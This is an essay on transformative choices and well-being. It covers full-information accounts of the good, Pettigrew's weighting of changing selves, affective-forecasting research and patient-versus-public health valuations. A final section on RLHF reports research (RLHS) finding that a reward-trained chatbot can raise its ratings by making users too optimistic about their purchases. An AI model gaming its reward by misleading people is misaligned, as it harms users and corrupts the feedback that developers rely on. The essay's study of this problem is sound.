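*Full-information accounts* of a person's good replace Mill's panel with a single judge, the person herself as she would be if she knew everything relevant. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces these accounts to Mill and lists Henry Sidgwick, John Harsanyi and John Rawls among their defenders. Sobel's examples show why a person's actual desires don't determine her good. Someone may long to marry a high-school sweetheart who would make her miserable, and someone who has never tasted pineapple may not desire it even though he would love it. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) rejects these theories but grants that it is appealing to make a person's good depend on something in herself, since otherwise she might have no reason to take an interest in it.

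Richard Brandt held that a thing is good if a person would desire it after what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) describes this as a procedure in which the person repeatedly and vividly represents to herself everything in the science of her day, publicly available evidence and the principles of logic that could affect her desires. Peter Railton made the informed self an adviser, who says what she would want her actual, uninformed self to want or pursue. This can differ from what the adviser wants for herself. An adviser who knows how Vegemite tastes is no longer curious about it, but she may still want her uninformed self, who is curious, to find out.

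David Enoch asks why someone who thinks desires make things good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. We put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no reason to replace the battery. Enoch concludes that preferring informed desires makes sense only if the informed self is detecting a value that is already there. Sobel answers with the example of testing which ice cream someone likes best. We might ask her to cleanse her palate and vary the order of the flavours, so that she judges the ice cream and not the toothpaste she used beforehand. We can do this without any prior opinion about which flavour is best for her. We give her information for the same reason, so that her desire responds to what the option is really like.

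This answer works well for ice cream. It also fits the Vegemite bet, where the chooser's utility for the toast would be the one she would assign it once she knew the taste. She still has to estimate that utility, as she does under Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Reflection. It is harder to say whether a fully informed self could exist when the options are whole lives.

### Whether one judge could know every life

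Velleman objects to Brandt that the same facts can be represented in different ways, and that people's desires may respond to the representation as well as to the facts. A patient who has read a full description of an operation may no longer want it after watching a film of it, even if the film tells her nothing new. "Vividly informed" can therefore describe more than one state of mind, and two equally well-informed versions of her could want different things.

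Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. Some experiences are revelations, after which facts a person already knew start to matter to her. Sobel writes of these facts that before such an experience we may be "dead to the import that we now find in them", a passage Villiger quotes as an anticipation of Paul. A judge who learned about each life from a report would know the facts but still be dead to their import.

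Alternatively, she could live the lives herself. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she will live the later ones differently. A woman who has already spent forty years as a currency trader can't find out what convent life is like for a nun who has known nothing else. To avoid this, the judge could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Suppose that as a nun she rated the convent 8 and trading 2, and that as a trader she rated the convent 3 and trading 9. When her memories return, she has both sets of ratings, and they average 5.5 for each life. She needs some further view about which set to trust, and it is unclear whose view that would be. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations these accounts remove help to give people their capacity to value things.

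Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices such as one between a religious and a secular life, where each option would make the chooser a different person. Norlin, reviewing the paper in 1995, explains her point by comparing licorice ice cream with peach. Eating licorice doesn't change a person's tastes, so she can go on to judge the peach. But with a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, choosing one means developing sensibilities that the other would stifle. A judge who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer either.

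Rosati also doubts that the adviser's verdict would have any authority. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to see how it hurts them. Her adviser, being fully informed, would have that empathy and so would want her to stop. But the woman may not care what her adviser wants, and someone who hates chocolate likewise doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self craves it.

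A related complaint is that these accounts identify a person with her current motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. Gerald Beaulieu answers it in his thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, by treating personal ideals as part of those motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, her adviser can start from that wish. If she has no such wish, defenders can question the assumption that a thing is good for someone only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gives for a view of this kind and finds that none succeeds.

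Gwern's blog post *Against utilitarianism* collects many of the replies to the objections about living many lives. Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, a standard no ethical theory could meet. One reader of the post remarked that he could easily judge a day with a good book to be better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Stephen Campbell would have the judge compare lives in pairs, and says that her ranking has to be accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that the judge can assess a life without adopting the point of view of the person living it, because knowing what something is like isn't in any important sense evaluative. This is close to Dougherty and colleagues' claim that Mary can know the Mystery Closet is worth entering.

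The baboons do show that people can make many comparisons between lives without perfect information. But Sobel and Rosati are interested in cases where each life would produce a judge who favours that life, and a small allowance for error doesn't help there. Another reader suggested that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some the other, the two lives are incomparable for her. This seems right where the disagreement remains after every correction. She would then have a set of permissible utilities, like Levi's, instead of a single number.

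Norlin and Murphy both observe that a weaker requirement might avoid the criticism. The judge would need to know only what the person is capable of knowing. This requirement works for Vegemite, since the chooser can learn the taste and remains much the same person afterwards. Paul's problem returns with parenthood, because a judge who has had a child may have gained new preferences along with the missing information.

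### Counting the selves at different times

Pettigrew's approach to changing preferences doesn't require a single judge who appreciates every life. A person's *local* utility function records how much she values outcomes at a particular time. When she makes a decision she uses a *global* utility function, which combines the local ones she has at different times. For an outcome in which she performs act $A$ in state $S$ and has local utility functions $lu_{1}, \dots, lu_{n}$ over her life, Pettigrew proposes the weighted sum

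$$U(A \,\&\, S \,\&\, lu_1, \dots, lu_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \beta_j \times lu_j(A \,\&\, S),$$

where each weight $\beta_j$ is zero or more and says how far she takes into account what she values at that time.

Suppose an applicant for adoption values parenthood at −2 and knows that if she adopts she will come to value it at 6. A childless life is worth 0 to her now and would still be worth 0 to her later if she lived it. Assume that the numbers are already on one scale, which is what Pettigrew's matching intervals are for. If her later self gets weight *w* and her present self gets the rest, adopting is worth

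$$-2(1-w) + 6w = 8w - 2.$$

Adopting has a positive value when the weight *w* is above 1/4. At a weight of 0.2 it is worth −0.4, so she should decline, and at 0.3 it is worth 0.4, so she should apply. She may know everything about how she would feel at each time and still not know what to do, because the result depends on the weight.

The answer also depends on how she divides up her life. Suppose she counts the present year once and then fifty years as a parent, giving each later year a fraction *d* of the present year's weight. Adopting is better when 50 × 6*d* is above 2, that is, when *d* is above 1/150. If she instead thinks of herself as having one present self and one later self, she might easily give the later self too little weight to change the answer. She would have to discount her future very heavily to get the same result counting year by year.

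Past selves can also count. If she longed for a family at twenty and valued parenthood at 4, and she gives that younger self a weight of 0.1, then adopting is worth 0.4 − 2(0.9 − *w*) + 6*w*, or 8*w* − 1.4. Her later self now needs a weight above only 0.175 for adopting to have positive value. Strohmaier and Messerli report that Pettigrew includes past selves because people benefit from sacrifices their earlier selves made. They object that she may misremember what she used to value. Pettigrew could reply that she should average over the pasts that fit her memories, as she does over possible futures. But past sacrifices seem to matter because someone actually made them, and she owes nothing to a younger self who only might have existed.

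More strangely, the sum can favor adopting even when neither the applicant's present self nor her later self prefers it. It counts each life only by the values of the selves who would live it, so it leaves out the later parent's opinion of childlessness. Suppose parenthood makes the applicant value everything more, so that as a parent she gives parenthood 6 but would give her old life 8. Her present self doesn't want to adopt either. With equal weights, the sum is still 2 for adopting and 0 for declining. Pettigrew could reply that what counts is how much she values the life she actually has, which is a coherent aim but quite different from giving each of her selves what it prefers.

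### How to set the weights

A natural proposal is to give a future self more weight the closer its values are to one's present values. Pettigrew sees some merit in this, since a left-wing voter who expects to drift to the right needn't vote today as her future self would like. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which Strohmaier and Messerli summarise, he gives a self more weight the more memories, beliefs and values it shares with the present self. They illustrate why with a student who despises people who care about money but takes a business degree because he expects to become one of them. Giving that future self so much weight would leave him feeling alienated from his own decision.

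But Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong if the applicant gives her future self little weight just because that self values family over friends, and so declines to adopt. She has favoured her present values only because they are her present ones, although she regards the others as perfectly acceptable. He doubts that she can solve the problem by consulting her preferences about preferences. She now prefers to value friends over family, but if she adopts, she will probably prefer to value family over friends, so these preferences conflict too.

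Ullmann-Margalit recommended consulting these *higher-order preferences*. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the appeal with Harry Frankfurt's drug addict, who wants the drug but would rather not want it. Most of us would side with the second wish. They object that there is no general reason to think higher-order preferences are wiser. Someone may very much want to be the kind of person who loves family life, but be miserable once she has a family.

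Strohmaier and Messerli find the weighted sum more promising than its rivals but worry about how Pettigrew narrows the choice of weights. Rationality places few limits on the weights, so he appeals to what is reasonable, including broadly moral ideas about obligations to oneself and about selling out. A person who rejects all such ideas would apparently be unable to choose. Perhaps more accurately, she could choose in many ways, as Levi's agent can when more than one option passes his test.

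### Other answers to the conflict

On Isaacs's view, only present utilities count, so the applicant, who values parenthood at −2, should decline. One argument for this view is that rational choice means taking effective means to one's ends, and the ends of one's future self are not yet one's own. The view is most appealing in Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit great estates. He fears that wealth will corrupt him and asks his wife to regard him as dead if he loses his ideals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to show that he regards the future landowner as someone else. If he is right, the landowner has no more claim on him than any other rich man.

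The view looks worse in a case that Strohmaier and Messerli describe. Luke admires hard work and expects that one day he will want to retire and go fishing. He resents this so much that he saves less, to make sure his older self can't afford it. If only his present preferences matter, he is being rational. A defender can repeat Isaacs's point that present utilities can already include concern for later ones, and add that counting the later ones separately would count them twice. Most people's present utilities do include this concern, but Luke's don't, so the reply doesn't apply to him.

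R. A. Briggs suggested in 2015 that a person should privilege the preferences she actually has over those she merely would have had, without favouring the present over the future. This is fair to Luke's older self, because Luke will really have those wishes. It is less helpful when the choice determines which preferences become actual. If the applicant adopts, she will actually have decades of valuing parenthood at 6, whereas if she declines, she will never actually have preferences that favour it. Either choice will therefore have been right by the preferences it produces, so she needs something more to decide between them in advance.

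Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), denies that people usually face the conflict all at once. A student takes a course on classical music because she hopes to come to love it. At first she may need the prospect of a good grade to get through a symphony. She knows that this is a poor reason and that she doesn't yet understand the better one, but she is trying to become someone who does. Callard holds that the student can act rationally on this partial grasp of a value, and that what she later comes to understand explains what she was after from the beginning.

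This describes many would-be parents better than the picture of two opposed selves, since they have spent years getting to know other people's children and trying to become patient. It doesn't cover the applicant who sees nothing attractive in parenthood and merely predicts that she will. It also doesn't rule out aspiring to the wrong thing, since a recruit to a cult can work just as sincerely towards becoming someone who understands the leader's teachings.

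Paul objects that Pettigrew's weighted sum likens a person's future selves to third parties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul thinks this misses the problem, because the chooser wants to see the later life as her own but can't. The chooser can picture her present self with a baby, much as she might imagine a friend's situation, but she can't take up the point of view of the parent she would become, who has different concerns.

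The comparison with third parties is fair arithmetically, since the formula would be the same if the selves were members of a committee, but it is less clear that this is a defect. Luke also fails to identify with the old man who wants to fish, and giving that man's preferences some weight treats him better than Luke does. However, the formula doesn't give the applicant a reason to care about the parent she would become in the way she cares about herself. If she has no such concern, she will see a weight above 1/4 as a concession to a stranger.

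### Learning and changes of taste

The weights may not matter if the later self knows better. If someone expects Vegemite toast to be worth −3 to her, then tastes it and finds that it is worth 5, she has no reason to average the two numbers, because her earlier estimate was wrong. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish two kinds of preference change. Some changes come from new information about something a person already wants. In *fundamental* changes, she comes to want something different without having learned such information.

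One way to tell learning from a change of taste is to ask whether the earlier self would have agreed with the later verdict if she had had all of the later self's information but was otherwise unchanged. If she would have agreed, the change was learning, and the later verdict corrects the earlier one by the earlier self's own standards. If she would still have disagreed, the change was at least partly one of taste. For example, a man who loved loud concerts at twenty and avoids them at fifty has usually learned nothing about concerts that would have changed his mind at twenty.

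Nobody can carry out this test directly on a first-time parent, since she learns what parenthood is like through an attachment that also changes what she cares about. One of several kinds of indirect evidence is what she says she has found out. She might say she hadn't realised how funny small children are. If she has always liked people who made her laugh, her earlier self would have recognised this as a reason to become a parent. If she can report only that her career no longer interests her, that looks more like a change of taste.

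Another question is whether the verdict could have arisen without the experience. If a pill made everyone who took it love gardening, including people who had never gardened, their enthusiasm would be no evidence about gardening. The hormonal changes of early parenthood might work partly like such a pill, and comparing birth parents with adoptive parents would give some indication of how much they do.

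A person may also come to like what she has because she can't have anything else. Jon Elster discusses this as *adaptive preference*, and the kind that troubles him happens to someone without her intending it. In the fable, the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A parent can't return to childlessness, so her contentment may have arisen in the same way. For some conditions, we can check this by looking at people who have regained the other option, since former patients can rate an illness after they recover.

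Mill's requirement that a judge remain capable of both pleasures is useful here too. A mother who still enjoys an evening with friends as much as ever, but would rather be at home with her daughter, is a better witness than one who can no longer see what she liked about going out. The requirement also helps in comparing testimony from people who have changed in opposite directions. Converts to a religion and people who leave one often claim with equal confidence to have seen the truth. If those who left can still describe what drew them in, but the converts can't say what anyone sees in a secular life, that counts in favour of those who left, though it is far from conclusive because they may just be more articulate.

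It may be possible to decide a disputed case without settling how much weight the present and later selves should get. The applicant's value for parenthood would rise by 8, from −2 to 6. Suppose 3 of those points would come from learning and 5 from a change of taste. Her present self, if informed, would then value parenthood at 1, so even someone who counts only informed present preferences should tell her to adopt. If only 1 point would come from learning, her informed present value is −1, and adopting is better only if the later self's weight is above 1/7. The split is artificial, because what she learns may matter to her only once her tastes have changed. But if she can make it even roughly, and is confident that more than 2 of the 8 points would come from learning, she can ignore the weights.

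## How accurately people predict experiences they have not had

Paul's argument depends partly on the factual claim that people can't reliably imagine kinds of experiences they have never had. Psychologists have spent decades comparing what people expect to feel with what they later report, and their findings can be used to check this claim.

Judging a prediction requires separating several meanings of "utility". Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, use a distinction they credit to Daniel Kahneman and co-workers including Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin. *Decision utility* is the value on which a person bases a choice, so an observer can infer it from what she chooses. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels to her, and *predicted utility* is how good or bad she expects it to feel. If our chooser declines the Vegemite bet, the toast's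 decision utility for her is at most 1. If eating it would have pleased her more than losing a pound would have bothered her, its experienced utility is above 1 and her preference was mistaken.

A preference can be called accurate if it ranks options by how good the person would find them to live through. This standard works better for choosing breakfast than for deciding whether to leave money to a hospital, because the giver will never experience the bequest's effects. If an experience changes what the person enjoys, the standard also leaves open whether their earlier or later feelings count.

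People can choose correctly even when they misjudge how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose the chooser thinks the toast is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to her, an average of −1. Both figures are twice as large as they should be, so the correct average is −0.5. If she exaggerates everything else to the same extent, she will still make the right choices, because doubling every utility only changes the unit. But if the alternative is a stale biscuit that she correctly values at −0.8, she will eat the biscuit, although the toast has the higher expected utility. It therefore matters whether people mispredict new experiences by more than familiar ones.

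### Whether new kinds of experience are harder to predict

In a typical affective-forecasting study, some people predict how happy they will be some time after an event, such as a football match or an HIV test result, and others report how happy they are after it has happened. The predicted reactions are usually stronger and longer than the reported ones, a difference psychologists call the *impact bias*.

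Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, used this research to test Paul's claim. They sorted 84 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by whether the event was both epistemically and personally transformative. They excluded many, mostly because the studies had asked about particular emotions instead of happiness in general, or had mixed the two kinds of event. That left four studies of transformative events, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of other events, with 4,104.

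The effect size for each study was the gap between predicted and reported happiness, divided by the spread of people's answers. The average was calculated from the absolute values of these effect sizes, so that overestimates and underestimates couldn't cancel out, with more weight given to larger studies. It was 0.7057 for transformative events and 0.6969 for the others. Both are medium-sized errors by the usual rule of thumb, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.486).

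A study may find no significant difference only because it has too little data to detect one. Mathony and Messerli therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. They set the limit at 0.24 standard deviations, the smallest difference they found that clinical researchers treat as relevant, and the observed difference was significantly smaller than this limit (p < 0.001). They conclude that if predicting happiness is a fair substitute for imagining an outcome, Paul's main argument is mistaken.

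Christophe and Hansenne's *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (2021) cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Coteț and David in which people predicted their feelings about familiar events no more accurately than their feelings about unfamiliar ones. On a poster about their study, Mathony and Messerli suggest that having had an experience helps less than one would expect because people's memories of familiar events are also inaccurate.

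People in both groups overpredicted, which counts against making decisions by imagining how the outcomes will feel. Paul could accept this finding and still advise a prospective parent not to trust her imagination. But Paul would have to give up the idea that the parent's imagination is untrustworthy because parenthood is new to her.

The study probably does not support even that much. Mathony and Messerli decided themselves which events counted as transformative, and their example is a serious disease. Someone who receives such a diagnosis has usually been ill and frightened before, so she has some relevant experience to draw on, unlike a blind man trying to imagine colours. They also assume that being transformative is the only systematic difference between the two groups of events, but a serious disease is also worse than a lost football match and lasts longer.

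The equivalence result is less secure than its p-value suggests. The test has 2,367 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations that went into it. Counting each of the 48 studies as one observation would have given at most 46, so the test must have counted people. But effect sizes are calculated for studies, and the 926 people in the transformative group supplied only four. Based on the published figures, those four effect sizes seem to have had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which would give their average a standard error of about 0.15. The test's limit of 0.24 standard deviations corresponds to a gap of only 0.101 between the two groups' averages, and four studies can't show that the true gap is smaller than that.

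Averages can also hide how badly individuals predict. If two people forecast 8 and 4 and later report 4 and 8, the average forecast is right although each person was wrong by 4. In most of this research, the people who forecast are not the people who report, so the comparison doesn't show whether anyone's forecast matched their own reaction, which is what a prospective parent needs to know. Mathony and Messerli also acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants imagined experiencing the event themselves or reasoned about how people generally react.

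### What the forecasting question asks

Some of the overprediction may come from how researchers ask the question. The meta-analysis that Mathony and Messerli re-sorted comes from *Accuracy and Artifact*, by Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), who think many participants predict how they will feel about an event but later report how they feel in general. Asked to imagine that their candidate has won and to say how happy they will be in general, participants predict how happy they will be about the victory. After the election, researchers ask how happy participants are these days without mentioning the result, and participants answer about their lives.

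Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 American students who supported Barack Obama or John McCain in 2008. Three weeks before the election, the students predicted how happy they would be if Obama won. One to three days after he won, half rated their general happiness and half rated their happiness about the result. The table gives the size of the average error in each group, measured the same way as Mathony and Messerli's effect sizes.

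| | Later asked about happiness in general | Later asked about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Obama supporters | 0.48, too happy a forecast | 0.17, not happy enough |
| McCain supporters | 1.44, too unhappy a forecast | 0.05, not significant |

The wording of the first question made almost no difference. Obama supporters predicted 7.43 on a nine-point scale when asked how happy they would be in general and 7.50 when asked how happy they would be about the result. In a separate group of students, 75 to 81 per cent of those who answered the general question said they took it to be about the election.

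Levine and colleagues then tried to clear up the misunderstanding. Students predicted how happy they would be in general if they got a lower exam grade than they expected, as 77 per cent of them did. Those who answered only the usual question predicted 4.42 and later reported 6.36. Others first answered separate questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. They then predicted 5.40 and later reported 6.03. Clearer wording reduced the average error by about two thirds, from 1.94 to 0.63.

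This is persuasive evidence that the impact bias is smaller than earlier studies implied, but weaker evidence that individuals know how they will feel. In the election study, predictions and later feelings about the result had a correlation of 0.89, but that figure combines supporters of two candidates, and knowing which one a student supported would make both ratings much easier to predict. In the exam study, students who got a disappointing grade predicted on average that they would rate their happiness about it at 4.34, and later rated it at 4.04. Yet across all the students asked, the correlation between predicted and actual happiness was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues mention a meta-analysis of 16 studies with an average correlation of 0.28, so people's forecasts accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in what they later felt.

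Following Levine's advice about wording, Christophe and Hansenne asked 295 people to choose an event in their own lives that was due in four weeks, such as dinner with a mother-in-law or signing for a new house, and predict how they would feel about it. The researchers telephoned within eight hours of the event to ask how they felt about it. People tended to underestimate their later ratings, more so for unpleasant events. How often people had been through the event before didn't explain how accurate their predictions were.

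Mathony and Messerli reply that their comparison doesn't depend on whether the impact bias is real, because they were only looking for a difference between two groups of studies. That is right if misreadings inflate the error equally in both groups, but misreadings that inflate it more for ordinary events could hide a real difference.

It isn't obvious whether a prospective parent should ask how she would feel about being a parent or how she would feel in general. The two answers differ for an election because people's feelings about it hardly affect the rest of their week. But parents of a small child spend much of the day dealing with the child, so how they feel about being parents is presumably a large part of how they feel in general. Studies of elections and exams may therefore exaggerate how much the wording of the question would matter for her.

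### Asking someone who has had the experience

If imagination is unreliable, a person can ask somebody who has had the experience, which psychologists call *surrogation*. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) compared surrogation with imagination in two experiments. In the first, undergraduate women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some of them saw a photograph of the man and a profile with details such as his age, home town and favourite film, while the others saw only how another woman had rated her own date with him, from 1 to 100. The women who saw the rating predicted more accurately. The second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation of them, had the same result.

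Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that people predicted their reaction to an event 30 to 60 per cent more accurately when they knew how someone else had reacted to it. Both the participants and independent judges thought that information about the event itself would help more. In National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, Gilbert doubts that people will use this method, because they find it hard to believe that a neighbour's experience could be a better guide than their own best guess.

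These women had all met men before and could draw on that experience when they looked at the profile, so a speed date was not a new kind of experience for them. The result therefore casts doubt on the view that, when people can imagine an outcome, imagining it is the best way to judge it. It also suggests that a person should rely even more on other people's reports when she has no relevant experience to help her imagine the outcome.

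But the usefulness of reports also depends on how much people differ. Suppose individual reactions to an experience vary around an average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the chooser knows nothing that sets her apart. If she predicts her own reaction from the average report of *n* other people, her typical error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}.$$

If women's ratings of a particular date have a standard deviation of 10 points, predicting one woman's rating from another's report gives a typical error of about 14 points, and averaging a hundred reports reduces it to about 10. If parents' ratings of parenthood have a standard deviation of 30 points, the typical error is about 42 with one report and stays at 30 or more however many reports are averaged. This fits Paul's view that testimony can settle the choice about the Mystery Closet but not the one about parenthood.

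Close observers are not an adequate substitute for people who have had the experience. *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy‐related problems* describes a survey of 156 surgeons, nurses, trainees and students about life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. The respondents ranked possible answers to a patient questionnaire by how much each would affect quality of life, and about half gave rankings that matched the patients' ranking poorly. Four in five chose having to change the bag often as one of the worst problems, although it isn't among the seven problems in the score built from patients' answers.

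### People who have known both conditions

Researchers in health economics have studied the same question on a larger scale, because they need numbers for how good or bad life with an illness is. In one method, the *time trade-off*, as *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration* explains it, a person who expects to live another 20 years says how many of them she would give up to spend the rest in perfect health. If she would give up 10, her condition has a utility of 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect health.

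People with a condition usually rate life with it more highly than people without it do. A childless person might take this as evidence that outsiders' fears are often exaggerated, but the difference doesn't show which group is right, because each has recent first-hand knowledge of only one of the lives it is comparing. Former patients should be better judges by Mill's test, because they have lived both with and without the condition.

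Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 people who had received a colostomy, 100 of whom had later had it reversed, restoring normal bowel function. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as the public. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, which covers research on colorectal cancer, gives a gap of 0.20 between former and current patients' valuations. For someone with 20 years to live, that gap means being willing to give up four more years to live without a colostomy.

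Smith and colleagues doubt the former patients' memories. The patients may have worked out how bad the colostomy must have been from a general theory about such experiences, as the public presumably does, rather than recalling what it was like.

Former patients may accurately remember a period that was worse than later years with the condition. *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* notes that many patients' assessments of life with a disability or disease become more positive after several years. Someone whose colostomy was temporary may not have had it long enough for this to happen, in which case her memories would be a good guide to the first months but not to the tenth year.

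Both groups could also be right about how the condition feels and still give different answers. *It must be awful for them* draws on Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, according to which people judge a state by how far it is from what they are used to. A current patient is used to life with the bag, while a former patient is used to life without it and considers losing that. What the patients care about may also have changed. *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* lists *response shift*, in which illness changes how people assess their lives, as a known cause of the gap between patients and the public. A man who loved swimming may take up chess while he is ill and return to swimming once he recovers. The dispute is then about which of his preferences should count, and better memory wouldn't settle it.

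Researchers could separate some of these explanations by following the same patients through the reversal. If people report good days while they have the colostomy and later say those days were bad, they are misremembering. If they recall the days correctly but would now give up more years of life to avoid them, their reference point or their values have changed. The time trade-off alone can't distinguish the two because it is based on a choice, and so measures decision utility. Daily reports would come closer to measuring experienced utility.

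The gap between patients and the public also varies with the condition. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, about 200 patients and 221 members of the public valued the same descriptions of a bowel disease. Patients put the severe form at 0.73 and the public at 0.65, but the two groups gave the mild form almost the same value (0.87 and 0.88). In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found that pain patients gave pain a lower value than other people did, the opposite of the usual pattern. They had predicted this because pain has no clear outward sign. The public's mistake probably comes from not knowing what it is like to live with pain for years. It can't come from never having felt pain, because almost everyone has.

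The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) explains the usual error in a similar way. People asked how happy a blind person is tend to imagine *becoming* blind instead of *being* blind, so they picture the shock and not the years that follow. They can partly correct this mistake without having the experience. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe research by Peter Ubel and others in which exercises that drew people's attention to adaptation reduced the bias. A prospective parent could do the same by imagining an ordinary day in the child's fifth year instead of the day of the birth, though the exercise would still leave out feelings she has never had.

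### How people approach transformative choices

Reuter and Messerli's survey seemed to show that people don't treat what being a parent feels like as the main consideration in deciding whether to have a child. Chituc and colleagues, who include Paul herself, think people may give it little weight because they can't assess it, a tendency psychologists call the *evaluability bias*. They compare this to a novice buying a diamond, who may care about clarity but goes by size because he can't judge clarity.

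A repeat of the survey with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40 produced the same order of importance. On average, participants rated the importance of what parenthood would feel like at 8.01 out of 10, below discussing it with a partner (9.27), cost (8.95) and consistency with other goals (8.70). They then considered an imaginary machine that would let them spend 24 hours in their own future as a parent and return with vivid memories of it. Seventy-six per cent said they would use it, and 91 per cent of those said they would pay. The median offer was $150, but a few very large offers, up to $10 million, raised the mean to $137,450. Among people who leaned towards having children but weren't sure, 96 per cent said they would use the machine, compared with 47 per cent of those who were certain they didn't want any.

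So people do want to know what parenthood would be like, especially when they are undecided. This counts against reading the original survey as evidence of indifference, but it doesn't show that the felt quality matters most to them. Chituc and colleagues didn't ask what participants would pay to learn exactly what a child would cost, or how a partner would cope. An imaginary day in the future would also appeal to anyone who is merely curious, and people spend imaginary money easily. It is also unclear whether participants gave the felt quality a low rating at all, since they rated its importance directly and 8.01 is a high score.

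McCoy and Ullman (2019), writing from cognitive science in *Transformative decisions and their discontents*, largely accept Paul's account, but direct tests of it are rare. Crockett (2026), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, explains that researchers can hardly create transformative experiences on demand, except with psychedelic drugs, which they can give under controlled conditions. Other researchers collect people's accounts of their big decisions in their own words, as Hechtlinger and colleagues did in 2024, or follow people over time. Crockett also raises the possibility that people lose knowledge as well as gain it, and no longer know what their earlier experiences were like for them. If this happens to parents, they would be less able to help a childless person compare life with and without children.

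Yudkin, Prosser and colleagues (2022), in *Prosocial correlates of transformative experiences at secular multi-day mass gatherings*, asked people at events lasting several days whether they had expected the event to transform them and whether it had. About half of the participants did not expect to be even somewhat transformed, but 46.7 per cent of that group said that they had been at least somewhat transformed. These are self-reports, and being "somewhat" transformed by a gathering is very different from becoming a parent. Expectations still had some predictive value, since people who expected to be transformed were much more likely to say that they had been.

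## Goals for AI systems that must weigh human experiences

People often predict their own feelings badly, and developers train many AI systems on choices or ratings that depend on these predictions. Such a system learns what people expected of an outcome when they chose or rated it. If they had never experienced anything like it, their expectations may differ a good deal from how they would find it.

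### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A common training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and developers use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each output a score. The standard assumption is that a person's chance of choosing *A* over *B* depends on the gap between their scores:

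$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Developers fit the model by adjusting the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If people choose *A* 73 per cent of the time, for example, *A*'s score ends up about 1 higher than the alternative's. Developers then train the AI system to produce outputs with high scores.

This assumes that a person's choices reflect a fairly stable utility function. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose preferences changed partway through a series of moral judgments, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. When the change was drastic and the cases had many features, methods that chose each question based on earlier answers did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. These methods were still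 relying on answers that no longer applied. A person's answers about parenthood before and after having a child could mislead a system in the same way, though Keswani and colleagues don't discuss such cases.

Ratings can also be wrong when preferences are stable. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish the value a person expects when she gives her rating from the value an observer would expect with separate information about the world. In simplified form,

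$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}[U(s)],$$

where *b* stands for her beliefs about the world after talking to the system, *p* for the probabilities in a simulation kept apart from that conversation, and $U(s)$ for her utility if the world is in state *s*. A system trained on the first quantity can raise its score by making her too optimistic. Their remedy is to show raters a simulated outcome before they give their rating.

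One study compared a shopping chatbot trained on immediate feedback with one trained with simulated outcomes. The 200 participants had to buy items that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buyers gave the first chatbot an average rating of 3.74 out of 5, which fell to 2.65 after they learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The second chatbot's average was 3.69 before they learned this and 3.71 after. With the first chatbot, 64 per cent of buyers regretted their purchase, compared with 23 per cent with the second.

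However, $U$ is the same function in both of Liang and colleagues' formulas. The buyer is wrong about which television she will get, but she knows what 8K resolution is worth to her. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite may know exactly what she will be eating and still be wrong about $U$. Showing her a simulated outcome would then mean telling her how much a simulated version of herself enjoyed it. This is an inference from their model, since they tested no unfamiliar experiences, but it suggests that hindsight simulation would help with such experiences only if the simulation predicted feelings well.

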